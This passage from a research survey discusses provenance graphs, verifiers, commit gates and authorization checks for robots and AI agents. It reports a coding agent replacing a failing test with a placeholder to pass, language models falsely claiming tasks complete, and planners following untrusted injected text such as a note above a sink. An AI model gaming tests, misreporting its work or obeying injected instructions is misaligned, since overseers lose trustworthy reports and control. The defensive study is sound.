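The provenance graph gives every record a type. The grounded group contains observed events and attributed reports. A second group contains derivations, interpretations and recorded beliefs, and a third contains unverified material such as a model's guesses. Nothing based directly on unverified material can enter the grounded group. If a language model guesses that the cook prefers the left-hand sink, the robot may store this as a hypothesis, but even repeated summarizing cannot turn it into a report of something the cook said. Changing a record's type creates a new record and leaves the old one in place.

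The graph also gives a test of independence. The software traces two records *u* and *v* back to their recognized roots, *R<sub>u</sub>* and *R<sub>v</sub>*, and counts the records as independent only if

$$R_u \neq \varnothing, \quad R_v \neq \varnothing, \quad R_u \cap R_v = \varnothing$$

Each must have at least one recognized root, and they must share no roots. This requirement would catch the grasp monitor, because its root is the same gauge measurement.

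It would miss causes outside the records. Suppose that in 6% of failed grasps, the fingers have closed on the grate of the hob. The finger gap is then right for a handle and the grate pulls on the wrist, so both sensors indicate success. Their measurements have separate roots and pass the test. If each sensor's overall false alarm rate is still 10% and their other errors are independent, both give a false success in about 6.2% of failed grasps, instead of the 1% expected from full independence. The probability of *H* after two success reports is then

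$$\frac{0.70 \times 0.95^2}{0.70 \times 0.95^2 + 0.30 \times 0.062} \approx 0.97$$

This is closer to the 0.957 from one report than to the 0.995 from two independent ones. Errors can be independent only if the reports have separate roots, but engineers also have to test how often the sensors fail together.

He and Yu tested their rules on 24 cases, 19 of which contained a statement that the assistant should not make without qualification. In one of the 19, three summaries came from a single chat session, and in another a permission had expired. Accepting everything in storage let through all 19 statements, and checking only source labels let through 18. The full set of rules blocked all 19 and still allowed the five legitimate statements. In one of those five, the system had withdrawn one source but an independent one remained, as in the pot example.

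He and Yu wrote the cases and the correct answers themselves, so the results show that the program follows its rules on these examples. The test program receives a ready-made list of roots for each case instead of tracing a full graph. It also works on structured statements, so it never has to extract a claim from ordinary language, where a robot that listens to people would probably make many of its mistakes.

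### Claims that expire with their grounds

Software developers have a similar problem with claims such as "the tests pass", which may stop being true after the next edit. *Assay* (Tiwari, Vass and Singh, 2026) presents a ledger for claims that AI coding agents make. Each claim comes with a *hash*, a short code computed from the part of the program that the claim is about and everything that part depends on. In practice, the hash changes whenever any of this content does, and the claim is then stale.

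The choice of what to hash affects how many outdated claims a system misses and how many claims it rechecks. Tiwari and colleagues simulated random edits to four modules at a time in five public code collections. Hashing only the module named in the claim missed between 23% and 68% of the claims that needed a new check. Hashing the whole collection made every claim stale after every edit. Hashing the named module and its dependencies missed none, provided the program's map of dependencies was complete, and required new checks for between 7.9% and 81.9% of claims. That share was lowest in a collection where hundreds of example modules depend on one package, because a random edit rarely hits that package. It was much higher in a collection where the modules depend on each other in a long chain, because most edits there affect modules further along.

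Assay's ledger contains each claim, the command that ran, its result and the reviewers' verdicts. Failed tests stay in the ledger too. The program uses this history to compute whether a claim is accepted each time it needs the status, and never stores the answer. Any agent may make a claim, but only a reviewer or a human may judge it, and nobody may judge their own claim.

Tiwari and colleagues tested the program on twelve scripted scenarios. It blocked all nine attempts to cheat and allowed the three honest changes. In one attempt, an agent broke the code, replaced the test that would have revealed this with a placeholder, and ran the remaining tests, which passed. A careless reviewer accepted the agent's claim, but the program still blocked the change because fewer tests had run than before. The researchers designed both the checks and the attempts, so other attackers might do better.

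A robot could use the computed status directly. The "Status" row in the pot's record is a copy of a conclusion, so it becomes wrong if the software withdraws the reasons for that conclusion without updating the row. Mars Polar Lander's stored touchdown entry had this fault. Computing the status on every cycle may be too slow for a large graph, but the software can keep the last result and recompute it when a record it depends on changes or reaches its time limit.

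The ban on judging one's own claims also suits a robot, as long as the reviewer has its own evidence. If the grasp monitor approved the gripper controller's claim using the same gauge as the controller, its approval would add no independent evidence. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, that two models from one provider can share a blind spot.

Hashes work well for the digital things a proposition depends on. If a developer replaces the gauge's calibration table, every proposition that used the old one, directly or indirectly, can become stale at once. But the pot has no hash and can slip without any file on the robot changing, so propositions about the physical world still need time limits and fresh observations.

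### Costs and false confidence

Complete provenance takes up a lot of storage. Suppose a camera program tracks 20 objects 30 times a second and writes a 500-byte record for each. That makes 300 kilobytes per second, or about 26 gigabytes a day, not counting the images. A robot can save space by keeping full records only for propositions that a plan has used. But if it also deletes the images, engineers who later suspect the detector made a mistake can't run a better one on the same scene.

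The delay depends mostly on how the robot gets its evidence. In Zheng and colleagues' database test, two language-model checks took a median of about six seconds, more than half of which was spent loading the models. Reading the independent source added only about 0.3 seconds. Six seconds is a long time for a robot to hold a pot of hot water, but a wrist sensor can measure weight without a language model.

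The records also contain information about the people in the house. For example, the evidence that the way to the sink was blocked may be an image of a child. Even refusing a visitor access to a recording confirms that it exists. He and Yu would let the system give the same answer whether it has no record or has one it may not disclose.

Deletion is harder, because a deleted item can survive in summaries made from it. Ding and colleagues reviewed 435 works and found more research on storing and retrieving such records than on governing or removing them. A derivation graph helps by identifying everything that came from the child's image. The design by He and Yu leaves a marker in place of an erased item so that an engineer can see the robot once had evidence there, but the family may not want even the marker kept.

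After a spill, someone might also have a motive to change the records. Wang and colleagues found few reports of protection against this among the systems they reviewed. Assay signs every entry with a secret key, but it relies on its users to keep the key from the agents. An agent that could read the key could forge entries.

A record can be complete and unaltered and still be false. Even when the robot's fingers have closed on the grate instead of the intended object, the record may list two sets of reasons, separate roots and current calibrations, and a reader could easily take this detail for certainty. The household can test its records only by checking some of them against the actual state of the kitchen. If the robot assigned each of 200 grasps a 0.957 probability of success, about nine should have failed. If an independent check finds 30 failures, the error rates used to calculate that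 probability are wrong.

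## Whether the robot's own action worked

Robot software probably treats reports as facts most often when they concern the robot's own actions. Most of the reports it has to judge are of this kind, since every step of a plan ends with a message from a controller. By then the planner has already predicted the step's effect, so the message "grasp succeeded" seems to confirm something already in the model. A programmer who lets the message turn the prediction into an accepted proposition may not notice that a check is missing.

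Park (2026) calls the underlying assumption "execution equals success" in *Agentic Problem Frames*. Park is describing software agents that conclude a task is complete because a call to another program returned without an error.

Several components can miss the same failure. *PhyAgentOS* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) describes a gripper that closes on empty air instead of grasping a cup. The controller logs that the gripper followed its path within tolerance, the predictive model's expected state matches the observation, and the planner records that every call returned normally. All three signal success, but no component is assigned to check whether the gripper is holding the cup.

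### A failed grasp in a longer plan

Suppose the cook asks the kitchen robot to empty the pot and then put a frying pan on the front ring. The gripper's fingers close on the cloth over the pot's handle and the cloth slips off, but the software accepts that the gripper is holding the pot.

| Step | What happens in the kitchen | What the model now contains |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp the pot | The fingers close on the cloth. | The gripper is holding the pot. The front ring is free. |
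| Carry it to the sink | The arm carries the cloth to the sink. | The pot is over the sink. |
| Tip out the water | The wrist turns over. | The pot is empty. |
| Put the pot on the rack | The fingers open and drop the cloth. | The pot is on the rack. The gripper is empty. |
| Put the pan on the front ring | The pan comes down on a pot of hot water. | The pan is on the front ring. |

Every controller can correctly report that its motion finished. A sensor check after the fourth step would even confirm the entry that the gripper is empty, which happens to be true. The first physical sign of trouble appears four steps after the error and involves a different object, so an engineer who looked only at the last step would search for a fault in how the robot places pans.

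Longer tasks give such errors more chances to occur. Wang, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *RegenHarness*, write the probability that all *N* stages of a task succeed as

$$P(\text{all stages succeed}) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that stage *i* succeeds if all the earlier stages did. With the error rates assumed earlier for the gripper controller, 95.7% of its success reports are correct. If a task needs ten grasps, the errors are independent and the software accepts every success report, the probability that all ten grasps are real is 0.957<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.64. In more than a third of such tasks, at least one false grasp would enter the model.

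### From evidence to a committed fact

RegenHarness is a program that runs a robot's tasks, developed mainly at the AI laboratory of Country Garden Services, a Chinese property-management company. It keeps two sets of facts. *Observed* facts have a known source and age, and *committed* facts have also passed the system's checks, so the planner may count them as progress. The two sets correspond closely to attested and accepted propositions. Planners, controllers and predictive models can propose committed facts but cannot write them. The software numbers each version of its state so that it can identify the one a decision was based on.

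For the pot, the process would run like this:

1. The planner proposes the grasp and lists its *postconditions*, the propositions that must be true afterwards. Here they are "the wrist is carrying the pot's weight" and "the pot moves with the hand".
2. A supervisor program reserves the arm, records that it is about to send the command, and sends it with an identifier. If the acknowledgement gets lost and the supervisor repeats the request, it gets back the existing record and does not start a second grasp.
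3. When the controller stops, the software assembles an *evidence packet*.
4. A *verifier*, a component that judges from evidence whether a stated condition holds, examines each postcondition.
5. A *commit gate* decides whether the verdict may change the committed facts.
6. Once every step of the plan has passed, another check compares the outcome with the cook's original request.

The evidence packet has six parts:

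$$Z_k = (I,\; k_{\text{ctx}},\; O_{\text{before}},\; O_{\text{after}},\; P,\; \hat{\Delta}_k)$$

*I* identifies the task, the step and this particular attempt. *k*<sub>ctx</sub> is the state version the software based the command on, say version 41. *O*<sub>before</sub> and *O*<sub>after</sub> point to the camera images and wrist readings from before and after the grasp. *P* points to the estimated position of the arm. The last part is the change the controller proposes, "the gripper is holding the pot". The software keeps the packet even if the verifier rejects it.

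The verifier can find the conditions satisfied, violated or ambiguous, and other checks can reject the evidence as stale or the action as unsafe. Missing evidence never counts as success. A controller's "done" message may go into the packet, but the verifier cannot rely on it alone and should use sources independent of that controller where possible. RegenHarness also withholds the planner's conclusions from the verifier. If a language model has written "the cup has been grasped", the program moving the arm may read this as an intention, but the verifier never receives it as evidence.

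The commit gate then checks that the verdict belongs to this task, step and attempt, that the packet's state version is still current, and that the verdict covers every postcondition. A test of the weight alone would not be enough. If all three checks pass, the gate marks the step as done and updates the facts in one operation, so other programs cannot read a half-finished change.

### When a correct verdict does not count

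The verifier checks whether the evidence shows that an action worked, and the gate checks whether the verifier's verdict may change the state. Suppose the robot grasps the pot, puts it down because the cook wants to add salt, and then tries to grasp it again. The verifier is slow, so its verdict on the first grasp arrives during the second attempt. The verdict is correct, because the gripper did hold the pot the first time, but committing it now would record a second grasp that may not have happened. The gate rejects the verdict because its attempt number differs from the current one.

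In the opposite failure, a packet has the right identifiers and the current version, but steam has blurred its image. The gate alone would not catch this.

Dividing the work also confines the uncertainty to the verifier, which has to interpret images and forces and will sometimes be wrong. The gate compares identifiers and version numbers, which ordinary code can do exactly and a programmer can test thoroughly. The receipts in ETA served a similar purpose by tying each result to one call. If a single language model judged both the images and the identifiers, a convincing image might lead it to overlook an old attempt number.

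The version check can make the robot repeat observations unnecessarily. In RegenHarness, recording a new observation can advance the overall state version, even if the observation has nothing to do with the pot. If the gate rejects every packet from an earlier version, a routine reading from the fridge could invalidate good evidence about the grasp, and the robot would have to look again. A designer could reduce these repeats by giving each object its own version number, but the gate would then need a record of which objects each step depends on.

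### Two missions on a four-legged robot

Wang and colleagues tested RegenHarness on a real four-legged robot in an office building. Someone told the robot to check the storage area. It walked there along a 17.62-metre route, took eight photographs and had a vision-language model describe them. It then sent four of the images and a report to a chat group, walked back and spoke the result. The robot was 0.11 metres from the target on arrival and 0.17 metres from the starting point on return, by its own navigation system's estimate. The mission took 260 seconds. Matching identifiers and checksums link the spoken command, the photographs and the report.

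The second mission was an 18.83-metre circuit that ended where it began. The robot started 0.23 metres from its goal, within the 0.40-metre tolerance for arrival, so a program that tested only the distance would have marked the circuit complete before the robot moved. The supervisor also required evidence that the robot had left. The robot went as far as 6.20 metres away and came back before the supervisor counted it as having arrived.

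These missions show that the records can link the stages of a real task, and the circuit is a good example of a completion condition that depends on history. They don't measure how well the gate works. They had no baseline, no arm grasping objects and no independent measurement of the robot's position. The paper describes a comparison involving stale evidence, premature success reports and interrupted runs, but gives no results from it.

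### Success, failure or replan

PhyAgentOS, from Sun Yat-sen University and Peng Cheng Laboratory, organizes work into *sessions*. A session contains a goal, the robot and method to use, and the criteria for accepting the result. When the robot stops, the verifier computes

$$\mathcal{V}(G, S_0, S_T, \tau, H) \rightarrow \{\text{success},\ \text{failure},\ \text{replan}\}$$

from the goal *G*, the states before and after, *S*<sub>0</sub> and *S<sub>T</sub>*, the record of the execution *τ*, and relevant history *H*. The earlier state matters because the goal is often a change. A final image of the pot in the sink does not establish that anyone moved it there during this session.

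A success verdict moves the session to "succeeded", and a failure verdict sends its evidence for diagnosis. "Replan" means the robot should continue differently, for instance because the pot has slid to the back ring. The software then creates a new session linked to the old one and leaves the old record unchanged.

Unlike RegenHarness, PhyAgentOS has no verdict for inconclusive evidence, so it has to count such a case as a failure or a reason to replan. Either may be harmless with a pot, because the robot can look at the hob before it tries again, but a new attempt could be dangerous if the action must not happen twice.

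Liu and colleagues measured the effect of recovery in three simulated benchmarks. Learned control programs, which turn images and instructions into movements, made a first attempt. The verifier diagnosed the problem and let the same program continue only if that attempt failed. The table gives the smallest and largest improvement in each benchmark, with the control program's name in brackets.

| Benchmark | Task | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
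|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | Single tabletop tasks | 92.8% to 93.2% (π<sub>0</sub>) | 97.3% to 98.6% (X-VLA) |
| CALVIN | Five tasks in a row without a reset | 74.3% to 75.7% (X-VLA) | 38.9% to 45.6% (π<sub>0</sub>) |
| RoboCasa365 | Household tasks in a simulated kitchen | 35.6% to 42.8% (RLDX-1) | 17.6% to 26.8% (π<sub>0.5</sub>) |

Every program improved, but some gain is almost inevitable when only failed attempts are retried. The tests included no retries without a diagnosis, so they don't show how much the verifier contributed. In RoboCasa365, the verifier could also overturn a judgment that a successful run had failed, and the results don't separate these corrections from physical recoveries.

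The design also misses the gripper that closed on air, because the controller reported success and a verifier that runs only after a known failure would not have started. The developers connected PhyAgentOS to several real arms and wheeled robots, but they focused on safety checks and report no task success rates for this hardware.

### A dose that may already be in the cup

A robot in a care home commands its dispenser to drop one tablet into a patient's cup, but the connection fails before any reply arrives. The cup is opaque, the patient drinks from it straight away, and no sensor on the robot can detect whether the cup held a tablet. The robot has to decide whether to dispense another without knowing whether the patient has already taken one.

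Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *ADF-EA*, a paper from Huawei, prove that under certain conditions no controller can handle this well in every case. The effect must be one that must not occur twice, and the device must be unable to recognize a repeated request or undo the effect. Suppose there are two possible histories, *h*<sup>+</sup>, in which the first attempt worked exactly once, and *h*<sup>−</sup>, in which it did not work. The result needs four conditions:

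1. The intended effect has occurred in *h*<sup>+</sup> but not in *h*<sup>−</sup>.
2. Until the controller makes a new physical attempt, everything it can observe is the same in both histories, however long it waits and whatever readings it takes.
3. A new attempt is necessary to achieve the effect in *h*<sup>−</sup> and would duplicate it in *h*<sup>+</sup>.
4. No outside event reveals which history is real or supplies the missing effect.

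A controller then cannot guarantee all three of these properties: it reports completion only when the effect has occurred, it never duplicates the effect, and it eventually completes the task in both histories.

In *h*<sup>−</sup> the patient has had no tablet, so the controller must not claim completion yet and must dispense again at some point to complete the task. But it has the same information in *h*<sup>+</sup>, so it also dispenses again there, and the patient gets two tablets. If it never dispenses again, it avoids the double dose, but in *h*<sup>−</sup> the patient never gets a tablet.

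Choosing at random whether to try again does not help. Let *q* be the probability that the controller ever makes a second attempt. The observations are identical, so *q* is the same in both histories. The patient gets the missing dose in *h*<sup>−</sup> with probability at most *q*, and a double dose in *h*<sup>+</sup> with probability *q*. Guaranteeing that the patient gets the missing dose in *h*<sup>−</sup> requires *q* = 1, which also guarantees a double dose in *h*<sup>+</sup>.

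The designer therefore has to choose which guarantee to give up:

| What the robot does | If no tablet fell | If one tablet fell |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the dose as given | The report is false and the patient misses a dose. | The report is true, but only by luck. |
| Dispenses again | The patient gets one tablet. | The patient gets two tablets. |
| Never retries and reports the outcome as unknown | The patient misses a dose. | The patient has one tablet, but the robot never records the task as complete. |

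Engineers have long known that a program calling another computer may be unable to tell whether a failed call took effect, and Li and colleagues do not claim the general principle as new. Their result is useful to a designer because removing any one of its conditions avoids the problem. The dispenser could weigh its stock before and after each command, which would give different readings in the two histories. It could remember request numbers and ignore repeats. Or it could keep the tablet in a tray, where it can still take it back, until the robot confirms release. A nurse who had watched the cup could also say whether the tablet was dispensed.

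The robot cannot supply all of these by itself. RegenHarness gives repeated requests the same identifier, but if the robot's software crashes just after sending a command and then sends it again, the dispenser will release a second tablet unless it recognizes the identifier.

### Retry, repair or look again

ADF-EA applies this reasoning through a *contract* for each thing a device can do. The contract specifies when the action may run, what effect it should have, what evidence establishes that effect, and what may happen after an interruption. The software keeps unresolved attempts on record when a language model revises the plan, so an uncertain dose remains on record even if the new plan omits it.

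Consider a robot that has to open a cabinet, put an object inside and close the door.

| What the records contain | Example | What the software allows |
|---|---|---|
| An unresolved attempt and reliable evidence that the effect is absent | The robot tried to open the door, and a reading establishes that it is still shut. | A retry, if the contract permits it and the limit on retries allows |
| A verified effect that has since become false and that the next step needs | The robot opened the door, and someone shut it. | Opening it again as a repair, without using up a retry |
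| An unresolved attempt and no adequate evidence | The robot let go of the object, and no reading establishes where it is. | Another observation, or a stop |
| A verified effect that still holds | The door is open. | No repeat |

A shut door may therefore mean that the robot's action failed, or that the action worked and something else changed afterwards. Software that stored only the door's current state could not distinguish these two cases. Evidence that the door is open also doesn't establish that this particular command opened it.

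Li and colleagues prove that these rules prevent false completion claims and unauthorized repeats, provided that the contracts are correct, the accepted evidence is sound and current, and every command goes through the software. They state that the proof covers the rules but not every path through their program.

Their main experiment used a simple simulated device, three tasks and 17 conditions, such as missing or outdated evidence. They compared ADF-EA with direct commands and with their own versions of two published methods, ToolGate and Verified Tool Calls (VTC). ToolGate checks conditions before and after each call, and VTC checks the outcome before retrying. A separate program scored the 68 runs from the simulator's event history.

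| Result | ADF-EA | ToolGate | VTC | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions with adequate evidence, out of 14 | 14 | 9 | 12 | 11 |
| Runs that accepted completion with the goal unmet, out of 17 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Improper repeats of an action | 0 | 7 | 11 | 10 |
| Safe stops in cases designed to test stopping, out of 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The conditions closely match the distinctions ADF-EA was built to make, so a perfect score is less impressive than it looks. On six new combinations of familiar actions, without faults, ADF-EA completed five, while the other methods completed all six. One requirement in the failed case was to leave a fact unchanged, but the software wrongly called for an action to produce it.

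Tests in which language models choose the actions are somewhat closer to ordinary use. In a simulation of leaving a room, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash falsely declared the task complete in 6 of 18 runs with direct control and in none of 18 with ADF-EA. It completed all nine feasible runs under each setup.

Six runs in a simulated household show both the benefit and the drawback. In three, the experimenters shut a container that the robot had already opened. The software allowed the robot to reopen it, and all three tasks succeeded. In the other three, the robot put the object in the container, but the experimenters withheld the evidence of this. The software blocked all four attempts to repeat the action, and the language model eventually stopped trying. The object was in place, but the container was still open and the task was unfinished.

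No experiment used real hardware. The evidence came from the simulators' own records of the world, so the tests do not cover errors such as mistaking a cloth for a handle in a camera image.

### Ruling out what may still be happening

A robot can check for the effect of its action too early. If the dispenser needs up to 20 seconds to release a tablet, an empty cup after five seconds doesn't mean that the command failed. If the robot sent a second command at that moment, the dispenser could release two tablets.

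Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, handle such delays by keeping a set *B<sub>t</sub>* of every state that fits the observations so far. After action *a<sub>t</sub>* and observation *o<sub>t+1</sub>*, the set becomes

$$B_{t+1} = \{f(s,a_t) : s \in B_t,\ \mathrm{obs}(s,a_t) = o_{t+1}\}$$

where *f* gives the state that follows *s*, and obs gives what the software would then observe. For the dispenser, the set might begin with "the command failed", "the tablet has fallen" and "the mechanism is still turning". A reliable empty reading after five seconds removes "the tablet has fallen". The software still forbids a retry, because it would duplicate the dose if the mechanism is turning. A second empty reading after 20 seconds leaves only "the command failed", and the retry becomes safe.

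An action must be safe in every state that is still possible, however improbable. The software certifies completion only if the goal holds in all of those states and no pending effect can undo it. This protects against duplicates only if the designer has listed every possible behaviour. The protection would fail, for example, if a dispenser sometimes took 40 seconds and the designer had not listed that delay.

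The experiments used simulated software services, not robots, for tasks such as billing and updating records. In 37 cases, a planner that looked several steps ahead certified 28 safe completions, the same number as each of two sets of fixed rules and a method that looked one step ahead. The planner needed about 9.5 seconds of computing time to make its choices across all the cases, compared with 0.14 seconds for one of the rule sets. The goal was met by the deadline in 30 cases, but two of these were not certified. In one, the effect had occurred but no available observation could establish it. In the other, it occurred after the permission for it had expired.

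Zhu and colleagues then let two small language models each choose the actions in 29 of these cases. The models reached 9 certified completions out of 58 with the evidence alone, and 30 when they also had the planner's recommendation. False claims that a task was complete fell from 218 of 399 proposals to 76 of 272. The same safety check blocked unsafe actions in both conditions, and a false claim did not count as completion.

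The fixed rules alone had done just as well as the planner, but the study didn't test advice from them. It therefore gives a robot designer little reason to prefer the planner, which uses more resources. When the models had only the evidence, more than half of their proposals contained a false claim, so these models would have been poor at checking their own work.

### When the verifier is wrong

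None of these experiments measured how often a verifier accepts a failed physical action. A verifier's benefit depends heavily on whether it is wrong about the same grasps as the controller. Out of 1,000 grasps at the error rates used earlier, the controller reports success for 665 good grasps and 30 failed ones. A verifier that accepts 95% of the good ones would accept about 632.

| Share of the 30 false successes that the verifier also accepts | False grasps committed | Committed grasps that are real |
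|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 | 99.8% |
| 50% | 15 | 97.7% |
| 100% | 30 | 95.5% |

Without a verifier, the figure was 95.7%. A verifier that accepts every failed grasp the controller mistakes for a success makes the records slightly worse, because it also rejects 33 good grasps.

A verifier can also make the same recognition errors as the planner. If the same vision-language model chooses the object to grasp and later judges the image, it may mistake the pan for the pot both times. Withholding the planner's conclusions, as RegenHarness does, stops the verifier from copying them, but it doesn't change what the model can recognize.

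A verifier can also be too lenient. PhyAgentOS completed 22.0% of 100 tasks in the farming game Stardew Valley, compared with 18.0% for the main baseline, and its own verifier supplied the acceptance signal. In crafting, it reached 50.0%, compared with 23.8% for the best baseline. Liu and colleagues attribute part of this gain to the verifier accepting partly completed sequences that other systems rejected. Part of the gain may therefore come from an easier test.

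For the medicine, wrongly reporting failure is the more dangerous error. Suppose the dispenser works 98% of the time, and a camera over the cup misses 2% of tablets but never reports a tablet in an empty cup. Out of 1,000 doses, the camera reports about 40 cups as empty, but about 20 of them contain a tablet. If the robot dispenses again after every "empty" report, about half of those 40 patients get a double dose, even though the camera is right 98% of the time.

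Engineers can estimate these rates by staging failures. They can have the gripper close on air, a cloth and the grate of the hob, and count how often the verifier accepts the result. A perfect score in a small test does not show that the verifier never accepts a failure, because one that accepts 3% of failed grasps would still reject all of 100 staged failures about one time in 20.

### Effects that no sensor on the robot can show

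Some outcomes leave no trace that the robot can observe. A camera may show the patient raising the cup, but not whether she swallowed the tablet. The office robot's records contain receipts for the messages it sent and a note that its spoken report finished playing, but neither shows that anyone read or heard the report. The robot's final position also couldn't show whether it had completed its circuit, because it ended nearly where it started, but the software could use a record made along the way.

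Where that is impossible, the robot can record a narrower proposition, as it could with the finger gap. It may have good evidence that "the tablet fell into the cup at 08:00" but not that "the patient has taken the dose". Designers can sometimes make an effect leave a visible trace, for example by using a clear cup that the patient hands back to the robot.

If software can't check whether the action worked, a person has to say what happened. Park distinguishes equipment from people because software can check technically how equipment responded, but it must wait for a person to confirm, and a person can refuse the request. Even a nurse who tells the robot that the patient has taken her tablet may not have seen her take it. If nobody knows whether the patient took it, the robot should accept neither that she did nor that she didn't, and should tell the nurse that it doesn't know before the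 next dose is due.

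## What makes an action authorized

Even with conclusive evidence that no tablet had fallen into the cup, the care-home robot might not be authorized to dispense one, because the nurse may have cancelled the dose. Likewise, before the kitchen robot moves the pot, the software has to establish that the robot can move it, that moving it is safe, and that someone entitled to permit the move has done so.

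### Able, safe and permitted

Any of these conditions can fail while the other two hold:

- *Unable*: The cook asks the robot to carry a full stockpot, and the kitchen is otherwise empty. The pot weighs 12 kilograms and the arm can lift only 5.
- *Unsafe*: The cook asks the robot to take a 2-kilogram pot to the sink, which is well within its strength, but a child is standing in the way.
- *Not permitted*: The pot is light and the way is clear, so the robot could safely empty the pot into the sink. But the pot contains stock that the cook has been simmering since morning, and she asked only for it to go on the back ring.

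A planner tests whether the robot can perform an action by checking the action's preconditions. Engineers can test whether the action is safe by measuring forces, speeds and distances. Neither test would show what the cook wants done with her stock.

The cook can make her permission depend on safety by saying "take it to the sink if nobody is in the way". A child by the sink then makes the action unauthorized as well as unsafe. But if the cook never gave permission, a clear path does not authorize the action.

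Some older software already separated permissions from facts. *Probabilistic Agent Programs* (Dix, Nanni and Subrahmanian, 2008) describes agents whose rules label actions as permitted, forbidden, obligatory or done, or mark an obligation as waived. Facts about the agent's surroundings have probabilities instead. A permission can depend on an uncertain fact, but "permitted" and "done" are separate labels, so permission to carry the pot does not record that the robot carried it.

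### Who says it and who controls it

These labels leave open whose word creates a permission. Abadi, Burrows and colleagues (1992), in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, give a logic for deciding whether a computer should grant a request. A *principal* is anything that can make a statement, such as a user, a machine or a communication channel. "*A* says *s*" means that principal *A* has made statement *s*. "*A* controls *s*" means that if *A* says *s*, then *s* follows. Together they give the rule

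$$(A \text{ says } s) \land (A \text{ controls } s) \rightarrow s$$

Let *s* be the statement "the robot should carry the pot to the sink". An access control list for *s* lists the principals who control *s*. If the cook is on the list and says *s*, the robot should carry the pot. If a visiting child who is not on the list says *s*, the software can record that the child said it, but *s* does not follow.

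The logic also covers requests that involve several people. If the household requires both parents to approve moving hot oil, the list can name them jointly, so that one parent's approval is not enough. If the child says, "Mum says you can carry the pot," the robot has heard the child quoting the cook. Abadi and colleagues represent this as a statement by a separate principal, "child quoting cook". Unless the household has put that principal on the list, the robot needs to ask the cook.

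In this notation, *s* can be an order, such as "the file should be deleted", or a fact, such as the value of someone's encryption key. The same rule applies to both, so a designer has to separate the two kinds of trust when writing the lists. The wrist sensor is a good source for the pot's weight but has no authority over where the pot goes. The cook has that authority, even though she may be wrong about the weight.

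The rule also fits orders better than facts. The cook can make it permissible for the robot to carry her pot by saying so, but Bob can't put the laptop on the sofa by telling the robot it is there. For facts, "controls" is therefore usually too strong, because it leaves no room for a defeater. The robot should use its ordinary rules for evidence to decide whether to accept Bob's claim, and also whether to accept the claim that the cook gave her permission.

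### A sign that informs but does not command

Suppose someone has taped a note above the sink that reads "Sink blocked. Put hot pots on the floor." The robot may read every word correctly, and the note may be true, but the robot would be wrong to treat it as a command. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on robots that use large AI models, describes this mistake, which better text recognition would not prevent.

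The robot should use the note as evidence that the sink may be blocked. It can look at the drain or ask the cook where she wants the pot. The note alone does not authorize the robot to put the pot on the floor, because nobody has given the note's unknown writer control over where pots go.

### AuthGuard-R's checks

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) implements this principle as a program that sits between a language-model planner and a robot. The user's request first becomes a structured *mission*, which lists the permitted actions, objects, places and limits. The user confirms the mission and signs it cryptographically. The planner may propose any action, but it cannot change the mission.

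For mission *M*, action *a*, state *s* and time *t*, the program computes

$$\mathrm{Auth}(M,a,s,t) = \bigwedge_{j=1}^{m} C_j(M,a,s,t)$$

The large symbol means "and", so every check *C<sub>j</sub>* must pass. For a mission to carry the pot to the sink before 18:30, the main checks could work like this:

| Check | What must hold | A proposal that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | The signature is valid, the mission is still active and it names this robot. | The robot repeats yesterday's completed mission. |
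| Object | The mission lists the object. | The robot picks up the frying pan. |
| Place | The start and destination are on the mission's list. | The robot takes the pot to the balcony. |
| Time | The mission has not expired. | The robot sets off at 18:40. |
| State | The conditions in the mission hold, such as "the lid is on". | The lid is on the worktop. |
| Provenance | Every protected field comes from a source entitled to set it. | The destination comes from the note above the sink. |

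The provenance check uses a label that records where each value entered the system, not whether it is correct. An authenticated user may set a destination, and a trusted sensor may update the robot's position. A camera, a retrieved document or the language model may contribute observations or proposals but cannot change the mission. If the cook finds the sink blocked, she can sign a new version of the mission with a different destination, and the program will accept it.

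A separate safety program checks the same action. If *G<sub>A</sub>* is the authorization decision and *G<sub>S</sub>* the safety decision, the robot executes the action only if

$$G_A(s,a,t) \land G_S(s,a)$$

In an initial test, Chepuri and Srivastava wrote eleven unauthorized actions that broke no safety rule, along with seven legitimate ones. They designed the eleven to show that the safety program alone would let them through, and it did. With both programs in place, the robot's software blocked the eleven and allowed the seven.

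A further test gave two language models missions along with untrusted text meant to change those missions. Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed an action outside its mission in 23 of 120 trials, and Qwen2.5 7B did so in 86 of 120. AuthGuard-R rejected all 109 of these actions. The difference between the models is a good reason not to rely on a planner's own refusals.

The perfect score is less informative than it looks, because ordinary code that compares fields will reject every mismatch it is written to check for. A missing condition is the more likely failure. In an early run, the designers intended the robot to return to its base only when a trusted reading showed a low battery, but they had left this condition out of the mission, so the program accepted an unwarranted return. After they added the condition and replayed the action, the program rejected it.

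A program can also check an action correctly against a false proposition. If the robot's navigation system locates it in Room 101 when it is in Room 103, the program may approve an action in the wrong room. Chepuri and Srivastava prove that accepted actions fall within the signed mission, but their proof assumes that the robot's state estimate is right. They have not yet run the system with a robot simulator or with ROS 2, a widely used set of robot software.

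When a check fails or the program breaks down, the robot does not perform the action. To keep this rule from blocking emergency measures, designers can authorize a few of them in advance, such as stopping, relieving a dangerous force or calling for help, each under its own narrow conditions.

### A single path to the motors

These checks work only if the planner cannot reach the motors another way. *Auriga Technical Report* (2026), from a technical team at StellarEdge AI, presents software that lets a vision-language model control a two-armed robot in simulation. Every motion passes through an *admission gateway*, whether the model requests it directly or writes a program that requests it.

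For the pot, the model would describe a sequence in which the robot approaches the handle, closes its fingers, lifts, carries and releases. The gateway plans the sequence and returns a preview with the arm's path drawn on the camera image. If the gateway cannot plan every step, the robot does not move. Otherwise the robot follows the previewed path. After each movement, the gateway compares the gripper's position and orientation with the plan. If the error exceeds the tolerance, by default 10 millimetres or 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees), the gateway stops the robot and returns a receipt that lists the completed steps, the size of the error and the steps that did not run.

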